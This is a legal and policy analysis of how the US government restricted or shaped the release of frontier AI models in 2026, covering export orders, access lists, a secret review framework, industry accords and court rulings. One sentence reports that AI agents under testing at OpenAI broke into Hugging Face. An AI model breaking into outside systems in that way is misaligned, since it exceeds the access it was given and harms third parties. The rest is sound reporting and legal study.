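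Lifting the order settled the immediate dispute, and Anthropic no longer needed a special license to offer either model to foreigners. The company had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic published a list of commitments to the government at the same time:

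- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and provide staff to help with testing.
- It will quickly report serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will provide researchers and computing power for joint work on AI security.
- It will help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

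Some of this continued work that Anthropic was already doing with the government. Lutnick had mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" in his June 26 letter but gave no details. This makes it hard to know how much the government gained from the order and how much Anthropic would have offered anyway.

Commerce lifted the order without giving up its legal theory. It had claimed that it could treat a model as a controlled item, treat remote use as a release, and require a license for every foreign person. It could make the same claims in another letter. Mayer Brown warns that a broad reading would affect any company that offers AI-based cloud products to foreigners. On a narrower reading, Commerce was concerned only with models that could help people carry out cyberattacks.

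The department's later behavior suggests some caution. When BIS restricted the remote use of chips in November 2026, it did not define remote use as an export, so it did not turn the theory behind the June order into a general rule. This does not prove that BIS doubted the order, since chips and models raise different problems.

Developers still do not know what would trigger another order. The Cato Institute argues that people should be able to learn the rules in advance and that the government should treat similar cases alike. The June order did badly on both counts because Commerce had published no standard for how well a model's safeguards must work and did not restrict the other models that Anthropic said could find the same flaws. Secrecy can be justified while a weakness is open, but it is harder to defend once the weakness is fixed.

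Some earlier users did not immediately regain access to Mythos 5 when Commerce ended the license requirement. On June 30, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on restoring access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

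## Release limits without a legal order

Anthropic had withheld its most capable model from the public for two months before the Commerce Department sent its order in June 2026. No law required this, and Anthropic itself decided who could use the model. Officials soon became interested in who had access, and by the end of June they were asking OpenAI to limit a launch too.

### Limits that developers set themselves

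An early example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates from Brown University had also published their own copy of the full model, which took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train.

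OpenAI was publishing weights, so it could delay each release but could not undo it. A developer has more control over a hosted model because it can add or remove users at any time.

Anthropic used that control for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted these organizations to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

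The head start was short. On June 26, less than three months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skills. OpenAI ran that comparison itself, but the result fits what happened with GPT-2. A developer's own limit mostly delays the spread of a capability, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind its competitors are.

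Both companies later began to withhold abilities instead of whole models. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Astra as the first model to reach OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity risk. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Far more people can use a model released this way, but the limit holds only if the safeguards work, and the dispute over Fable 5 was about whether they did.

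### Ownership, contracts and identity checks

A developer needs no special legal authority to turn customers away. It controls the model and owns the computers that run it or rents them from a cloud company. American law generally lets a business choose its customers unless it discriminates illegally or violates antitrust law. A company that Anthropic left off the Glasswing list therefore had no government decision to appeal.

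The organizations on such a list have a contract with the developer that typically forbids them to share their access, attack other people's systems or use the model's answers to train a competing model. The developer can close the account of a customer that breaks these terms, and can also sue. An intruder has usually signed no contract, but may be committing a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

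Access to Mythos Preview was initially by invitation. Partners could use the model through Amazon's cloud service, among other places, and AWS told customers in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that their account team would contact them if they were on the allow-list. Anthropic later accepted applications, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate verification programs for security teams and life scientists.

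To check an individual's identity, a contractor usually compares a photo of an identity document with a selfie, much as when someone opens a bank account online. For an organization, a developer may also look at company records and ask about the intended use. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a check for organizations that requires a government identity document from a supported country. Each document can verify only one organization every 90 days, which makes it harder for one person to open many accounts.

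These checks establish who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. An employee can pass on a password, or a hacker can steal one. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The details of the breach remain unclear.

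Developers therefore also monitor what verified users do. Anthropic stores Mythos conversations for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. Some verified security customers that already had an agreement not to have their data stored can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic can monitor conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure.

Checking every user's identity document could also let a developer respond to an export order by blocking only foreign nationals, which Anthropic could not do in June. But Anthropic's programs mainly vet organizations, and an approved American bank may have hundreds of foreign employees.

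### Did officials influence who got Mythos Preview?

Officials influenced the expansion of the list, although there is no public evidence that they chose the first users. In April 2026 Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organizations to the original 50 or so. According to The Next Web, an anonymous administration official told Bloomberg that the White House opposed the plan.

The official was concerned about misuse and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing the government's own work with the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was already using it. The White House and Anthropic had only recently begun to repair relations after a dispute over military use of the company's software, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

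Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint. Its spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), said the company was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in". On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, more than twice the number officials had opposed adding five weeks earlier. It said the expansion followed several weeks of collaboration with partners, the security industry and the US government.

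The objection probably delayed the expansion, but it did not keep the list small. It is unknown whether officials had any names removed. The worry about computing power is troubling because it has little to do with protecting the public. An agency that wants more of a scarce product for itself has a reason to oppose access for other customers, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced the objection.

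Anthropic launched Mythos 5 three days before the export order. It was still working with officials at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26 in three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities in advance. At the officials' request, it limited the preview to trusted partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes these partners as around 20 government-approved organizations.

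It is unclear whether OpenAI or the government had the final say over which partners took part. OpenAI's statement that the partners' "participation has been shared with the government" could mean only that it told officials who was taking part. But a memo about the launch reportedly said that officials would approve access "customer by customer". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. His complaint makes more sense if officials could reject a partner.

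In its announcement, OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. The company called the preview a short-term step, and it released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after 13 days.

OpenAI held back Terra as well as Sol, the most dangerous model in the preview, even though it described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already public. Even Sol did not cross OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

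Officials may still have had a good reason to include all three models. OpenAI reported that even the smaller ones became much better at cyber tasks when they had more time to reason, and testers could have wanted to study the whole family. But the government published no explanation, so it is not known whether it considered a narrower request.

### The executive order of June 2

President Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), had already set out a regular process that could replace such one-off requests. It directs several agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as covered frontier models. Their developers can then give the government early access and work with it to choose trusted partners.

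The 30-day limit covers only the government's access before the release to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts. If a developer gave the government access to a model on September 1, it might not release the model to its first partners until October 1, and to the public until later. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

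The executive order's promise of no mandatory licensing or preclearance applies only to section 3, which contains the review. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, so the order did not stop Commerce from using its export powers against Anthropic ten days later.

Developers would also struggle to enforce the promise, because under section 5 the order creates no rights that anyone can use against the government in court. To challenge a license requirement there, a developer would have to show that the requirement violates some other law.

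### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to design the review in detail. On August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House presented the final version to invited companies in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they had to rely largely on memory. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

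Outsiders' information comes mainly from people briefed on those meetings. The table compares the order's public text with their account in Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026).

| | Executive order | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Who decides or reviews | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several offices carry out the review |
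| Government access | Up to 30 days, with confidentiality and security requirements | 30 days, with high-security storage, limited staff access and detailed logs |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | Unclear who qualifies, or whether foreign governments can |
| Open models | No separate treatment | Excluded |

The framework's reported definition of a covered model is vaguer than the order's. The order's threshold is classified, but a developer may be able to learn whether a model meets it. The framework reportedly does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One person familiar with it told Axios that the government was basically telling companies "you know what I mean".

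Excluding open models leaves out many of the leading Chinese ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. The government would gain little from a voluntary review of weights anyone can already download. An American developer could avoid the review by publishing its weights, but saving those few weeks would mean giving up control of its most valuable product.

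AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part in the August process. Attending a briefing does not commit a company to submit its models, and it is not publicly clear which companies formally joined or which models have been reviewed. GPT-6 Astra, released a month later, would have been an obvious candidate for review.

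More is known about the government's older testing program, run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tested Anthropic's safeguards. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

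News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* explains that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can see what the models could do if someone bypassed those safeguards. These agreements cover testing, not the choice of customers. It is unclear how they fit with the new framework, especially since the executive order gives the main decision to the NSA.

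A review before release also comes too late for some dangers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Restricting a model's customers does not prevent accidents during the developer's own testing. According to Axios, the framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals with that problem more directly. President Trump signed it on September 29 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four commitments:

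- Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess it too.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and see that problems are fixed.

A company could meet all four of these commitments and still launch a dangerous model, because none of them limits who can use a model or delays its release. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so audits may be much tougher at one company than at another.

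The companies have since accepted some deadlines. At a meeting on December 3, they agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, but existing law may allow limited enforcement. If a company falsely tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its models, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. The commission is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

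The accord may also create a legal risk for companies that follow it. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A developer can delay its own model fairly safely unless it has agreed with competitors to delay theirs too.

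### Why companies agree

The threat of an export order is the most obvious reason OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about Fable 5 with the White House on the same Friday that Commerce sent its letter. Fable 5 was still off the market when OpenAI announced its preview two weeks later. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI with a similar letter, but what had happened to Fable 5 made an explicit threat largely unnecessary.

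Government contracts are another source of pressure. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, says that the order has no penalty for developers that stay out of the voluntary review, but that they may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners.

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", Tom's Hardware reports. The dispute was not about the release of a model, but it showed other developers what could happen if they disagreed with the government, and they would probably consider it when deciding how to answer an official request.

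The government also needs the developers, which limits how hard it can push them. Cutting off a developer hurts agencies that rely on its model. The NSA was using Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation, and the White House was looking for a way to let other agencies use it too.

Reputation matters too, particularly to companies that need investors. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A public fight with the government could lower the price of those shares. Ignoring a security warning would hurt a company even more if criminals then used its model in a major attack.

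This pressure is much weaker on a company that wants little from Washington, such as a Chinese developer with no American contracts and few American investors. A person familiar with the framework told Axios that it relied on companies seeking the government's "good graces", and added that "China doesn't care about that".

### The dispute over informality

Supporters of voluntary testing say it combines useful expertise. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the new agreements helped the center expand its work "at a critical moment". Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said CAISI had technical and national security expertise that complemented the company's own testing. Developers may also be more open about a model's weaknesses if the testers cannot refuse them a license.

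OpenAI reluctantly defended the limited preview as the strongest path to a general release within weeks. The preview lasted 13 days, not much less than the 18-day order against Anthropic. The bigger advantage was that no customer lost a GPT-5.6 service it already relied on, whereas customers lost Fable 5 overnight. Officials can also withdraw a request easily because they have no rule to repeal. But the standing review could take longer than either case, because the government has up to 30 days and the partner stage that follows has no time limit.

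Critics object most to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country cannot regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules" (quoted in Fortune, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). A White House official told Axios that the government would not broadcast information just because it was unclassified.

It is reasonable to keep the cyber benchmark secret, because publishing it could show attackers which abilities officials fear most and let a developer adjust a model to score just below the threshold. But the government could, without helping an attacker, say who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a developer can object.

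The secrecy also affects companies unequally. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that developers left out of the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know little about. A small developer might be glad to avoid the delay, but it cannot plan for when its models become good enough to qualify.

Around 20 organizations could use GPT-5.6 for 13 days before their competitors could. OpenAI did not name them or publish the criteria for choosing them. A company denied access could not know whether OpenAI or an official had made the decision.

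Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. So far his description overstates the government's power, since a developer can still legally refuse to comply. It will become more accurate if every leading developer submits its models and none feels able to release one over officials' objections.

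Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, is concerned that nobody outside the industry can check what was agreed. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," it wrote in a post quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Without a record of earlier decisions, a developer cannot show that officials treated a competitor's model more leniently, and Congress cannot easily judge whether the reviews prevent attacks.

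Export control is only partly better in this respect, because is-informed letters are also confidential. But the letter to Anthropic had a date, a signature and a stated legal basis. Once it became public, Anthropic's customers could see what the government had ordered, and one of them could challenge it in court. OpenAI's customers had only the company's account of what officials requested.

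## Other statutes and the limits set by courts

The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic in June 2026, although that law is poorly suited to hosted models. The government has other powers over technology companies, but Congress wrote them to cut off foreign enemies, keep dangerous suppliers out of government systems, or make companies fill military orders first. None of them clearly allows officials to keep an American model from the American public.

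### Emergency economic powers

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. To use the act, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. The president can then block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

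For hosted models, IEEPA has an advantage over export law because it can cover services as well as items. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury Department's Russia sanctions already extend to certain cloud-based services. Since September 2024, they have barred Americans from providing customers in Russia with cloud services for software that manages businesses or designs and manufactures products. Treasury does not have to show that the Russian customer received a copy of the software. It could plausibly write a similar ban on providing hosted AI models to customers in Russia or China.

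A ban on every foreign user would be harder to defend, because the president would have to explain how serving a programmer in Toronto contributed to the emergency. IEEPA also gives little power over an American customer's account with an American developer, because such an account usually involves no foreign property interest. And Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter, so it could not simply copy what Commerce did in June.

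The Berman Amendment, which Congress added to IEEPA in 1988, also bars the president from using the law to restrict the import or export of information or informational materials, "directly or indirectly". In 2020 two federal judges relied on it to block parts of President Trump's ban on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, because banning the app would indirectly stop people from exchanging videos. A developer could make the same argument about a model that sends text to its users.

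Treasury can respond that its sanctions rules generally protect only material that already exists at the time of the transaction. Under these rules, an American publisher may sell a finished novel to a sanctioned country, but an American consultant may not write a report to order for a client there. A model's answers look more like the report. A court might not accept this distinction, because it appears in Treasury's rules and not in the amendment itself.

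Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in May 2019, applies IEEPA to information technology. It lets Commerce prohibit dealings in technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, if the dealings pose an unacceptable risk. Commerce used this power in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States.

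The order is aimed at imports, as Harvard Law Review points out, and an American model sold abroad does not come from a foreign adversary. Commerce could more easily use the order to block Americans' access to DeepSeek's hosted service. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a different rule under IEEPA that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large AI models. That proposal was closer to the concerns behind the June order, but it covered renting computers rather than using a finished model.

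### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. He only has to consider the order necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Willfully refusing is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

This power makes companies supply things, which is the opposite of what officials want when they ask a developer to hold a model back. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, warned Anthropic in February 2026 that he might use the act to make it provide its Claude models without restrictions on their use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

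Anthropic would have had a reasonable defense. Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were regular terms and that it sold no version of Claude without them.

The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, he could reserve so much of a developer's computing power for the military that little remained for a public launch. But before he uses the act to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the military's needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. These findings concern shortages rather than the risk that customers will misuse a model.

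The act is more useful for gathering information. In October 2023 President Biden used it to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president could bring back the requirement. Officials would then learn about a dangerous model before its release, but the requirement would not stop the release.

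The act also allows voluntary agreements between competitors, after a finding that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably work. Companies that follow an approved agreement get a defense against antitrust claims, and the signatories of the September accord might want that defense. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But an agreement would not bind developers that did not join it.

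The provision for voluntary agreements is permanent. The powers to set priorities, allocate resources and demand information expire unless Congress renews them.

### Two rulings on Anthropic as a supply chain risk

Supply-chain statutes let the government exclude a risky supplier from government systems and from some of the work its contractors do. They cannot take a product off the public market. In 2026 the Pentagon used two of these statutes against Anthropic.

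The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced on X that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Formal designations under both statutes followed on March 3.

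Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges to a designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged the other designation, under 10 U.S.C. 3252, before Judge Rita Lin in California. She ruled for Anthropic on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25.

| | Section 3252, Judge Lin | Section 4713, D.C. Circuit |
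|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Did Anthropic qualify? | No, because it openly disagreed about contract terms | Yes, because it trained restrictions into Claude |
| Was a hearing needed first? | Yes | No, because the government needed to act quickly |
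| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. Lin concluded that Congress aimed section 3252 at covert attacks and that a supplier does not become an adversary by being stubborn in negotiations. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals court read "manipulate" in section 4713 to cover changes made without a bad motive. The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no such motive under section 3252, the narrower statute.

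The courts also emphasized different facts about the technology. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems, and that its limits on military use were purely contractual. The majority focused on what Anthropic did earlier, when training the model. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

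The majority said such restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. Lin treated one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as much less serious. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, and nobody at the agency suspected malice.

The Pentagon presented a weak record in Lin's court. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo by an official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's own rules assigned the risk assessment to its intelligence under secretary. The Pentagon did not explain which less drastic measures it had considered. It first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim and said a future version might be "poisoned".

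Besides the formal designation, Lin had to judge Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic, which the government conceded no statute supported. The ban's breadth and the insults that came with it made punishment a more convincing explanation. She noted that the same Pentagon official emailed Anthropic on March 4, the day after the designation, to say "we are very close here" on a new contract.

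The courts' disagreement over free speech cannot be explained by the different statutes, because both courts had to ask why the government acted. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and objected only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin reasoned that Anthropic had also long restricted military use, and that officials began talking about a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public. On the evidence she describes, her explanation fits the wider ban better. The contract dispute more plausibly explains the removal of Claude from military systems.

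The D.C. Circuit's reading could affect many developers because almost every safeguard involves training a model to refuse something. National Law Review adds that the government could treat an ordinary software company as a risk because of the company's ability to cut off customers who do not pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts. A developer may now face an export order if its safeguards are too weak and exclusion from Pentagon contracts if they are too strict.

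Both cases may continue. The government appealed the temporary injunction Lin issued in March, but the appeal was put on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026).

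The government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20.

### What a court can review in an export order

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets courts review the decisions of most federal agencies and cancel those that are arbitrary or made without following the required procedure. Lin could therefore ask whether the Pentagon had explained its decision and followed its own rules.

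ECRA largely removes this protection. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, actions under ECRA are exempt from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. A company therefore cannot use the APA to argue that Commerce had too little evidence or ignored a milder option. Treasury has no such general exemption for sanctions, so Anthropic's customers could have challenged an action under IEEPA in court more easily.

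Two kinds of claims remain. Courts generally hear constitutional claims unless Congress has very clearly barred them. A company can also argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave it.

An *ultra vires* claim is much harder to win than an ordinary argument about what a statute means. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". To win, a challenger must show that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute.

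Commerce put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. The company argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights reasons. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown a sufficiently clear violation of the statute.

This weakens some of the best arguments against the June order. A judge could think that Commerce was wrong to treat remote use as a release and still let the order stand because the mistake was not obvious enough. The limit on informational materials in section 4817 offers a more promising argument because it specifies what Commerce may not control. The requirement to identify a technology through a process with public comment is also fairly specific.

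Anthropic might have had a stronger constitutional claim. Lin held that the government must normally notify an American company and let it answer the unclassified evidence before labeling it a security risk. Commerce's June letter gave no reasons and allowed no time to respond. The department could argue that a gap in a public model's safeguards was urgent, and cite the D.C. Circuit ruling that accepted a hearing afterward. That ruling binds trial judges in Washington but not in California, so the choice of court could matter.

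### When a request becomes a threat

Officials who only ask a developer to limit a launch are not using ECRA's powers, so its exemption from the APA would probably not protect them. But the APA generally allows suits only over final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences, and OpenAI could legally have refused the request to limit GPT-5.6.

Lin treated Hegseth's post on X as final agency action, even though it was informal. Hegseth had demanded immediate compliance, and the Pentagon could enforce the demand by quietly giving contracts to other companies. A polite request could also qualify if officials made clear that the developer had no real choice, but the APA would be of little use without proof of that.

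The First Amendment offers another way to challenge informal restrictions. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited one distributor to ask what he had done in response. The Supreme Court held that this system of informal censorship was unconstitutional, even though the commission could not punish anyone itself. The publishers brought the case, although the commission had written to the distributor rather than to them.

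*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) gives the current test for coercion. A plaintiff must show that the official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action intended to punish or suppress speech. The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with the group. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed.

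To decide whether a government request is coercive, courts consider the official's wording, the official's power over the recipient, any mention of consequences, and whether the recipient felt threatened. OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 arrangement as voluntary, which helps the government on wording. But Commerce had sent Anthropic its letter two weeks earlier, which would help a challenger show the government's power. Without evidence of an actual threat, a claim of coercion would probably fail, though a private message warning of another export order could change the result.

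A challenger would also have to show that officials were targeting speech. The government could argue that it was delaying a product because of its capabilities. *Vullo* helps the challenger somewhat, and Lin cited it when she rejected the government's claim that a dispute over contract terms could not involve speech. But in that case, Vullo had allegedly tried to weaken a group because of its advocacy. Nothing public suggests that officials objected to the views expressed in GPT-5.6's outputs or by OpenAI.

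Under *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), many customers' lawsuits would fail before a court reached these issues. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about the pandemic and elections. The Supreme Court held that they had no standing to seek an injunction. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had started doing so before much of the alleged pressure. The plaintiffs also could not show that officials were likely to cause them further harm.

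A GPT-5.6 customer would have better evidence of causation because OpenAI publicly said it limited the preview at the government's request. But proving future harm would be difficult because the preview is over, and the customer would have to show that officials were likely to delay another model it wanted to use.

Suing federal officials for damages would not solve this. The NRA could seek damages from Vullo because a federal civil rights law covers state officials, though an appeals court ruled in 2025 that she was immune. No equivalent law covers federal officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to create a right to sue them for damages over retaliation against speech.

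### Developers, customers and foreign users

| Plaintiff | Export order | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can sue, but mainly over the Constitution or a clear excess of power | Can refuse, or sue if officials threatened it to suppress speech |
| US customer | Can sue if the order predictably cost it access | Must prove that officials caused the loss and are likely to do so again |
| Foreign user abroad | Possibly a claim that Commerce exceeded its power | Almost no claim |

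The developer has the best case against an order because the order is addressed to it and it faces penalties for not complying. It also knows what officials said in private. But it may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June. It may also be reluctant to challenge a request, since a developer that has publicly called its cooperation voluntary would find it awkward to claim later that it was forced.

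American customers have fewer reasons to keep quiet, and one, Legion, sued over the June order. Even a customer without Legion's foreign staff could argue that its loss was a predictable result of the order, a kind of indirect harm that courts accept as a reason to sue. If developers become able to check nationality, most American customers will keep their access and have nothing to sue over.

The customer would still have a weaker due process claim than the developer. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew their nursing home's certification, even though they might have to move. An order against Anthropic harms its customers indirectly too. A free speech claim might be stronger, because in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Court protected Americans' right to receive publications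 from abroad. The customer would have to persuade a judge that a model's answers deserve similar protection.

A foreign user's legal options depend on where that person is. A Canadian living in California can generally invoke the First Amendment and the right to due process, but a Canadian in Toronto generally cannot, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution. The user in Toronto can still argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority, as foreign companies such as Changji Esquel have done in court. If the government restricts access through an informal request instead, the user has no such statute to cite, so a foreign bank that OpenAI left off its list of partners could do little except complain to OpenAI or to its own government.

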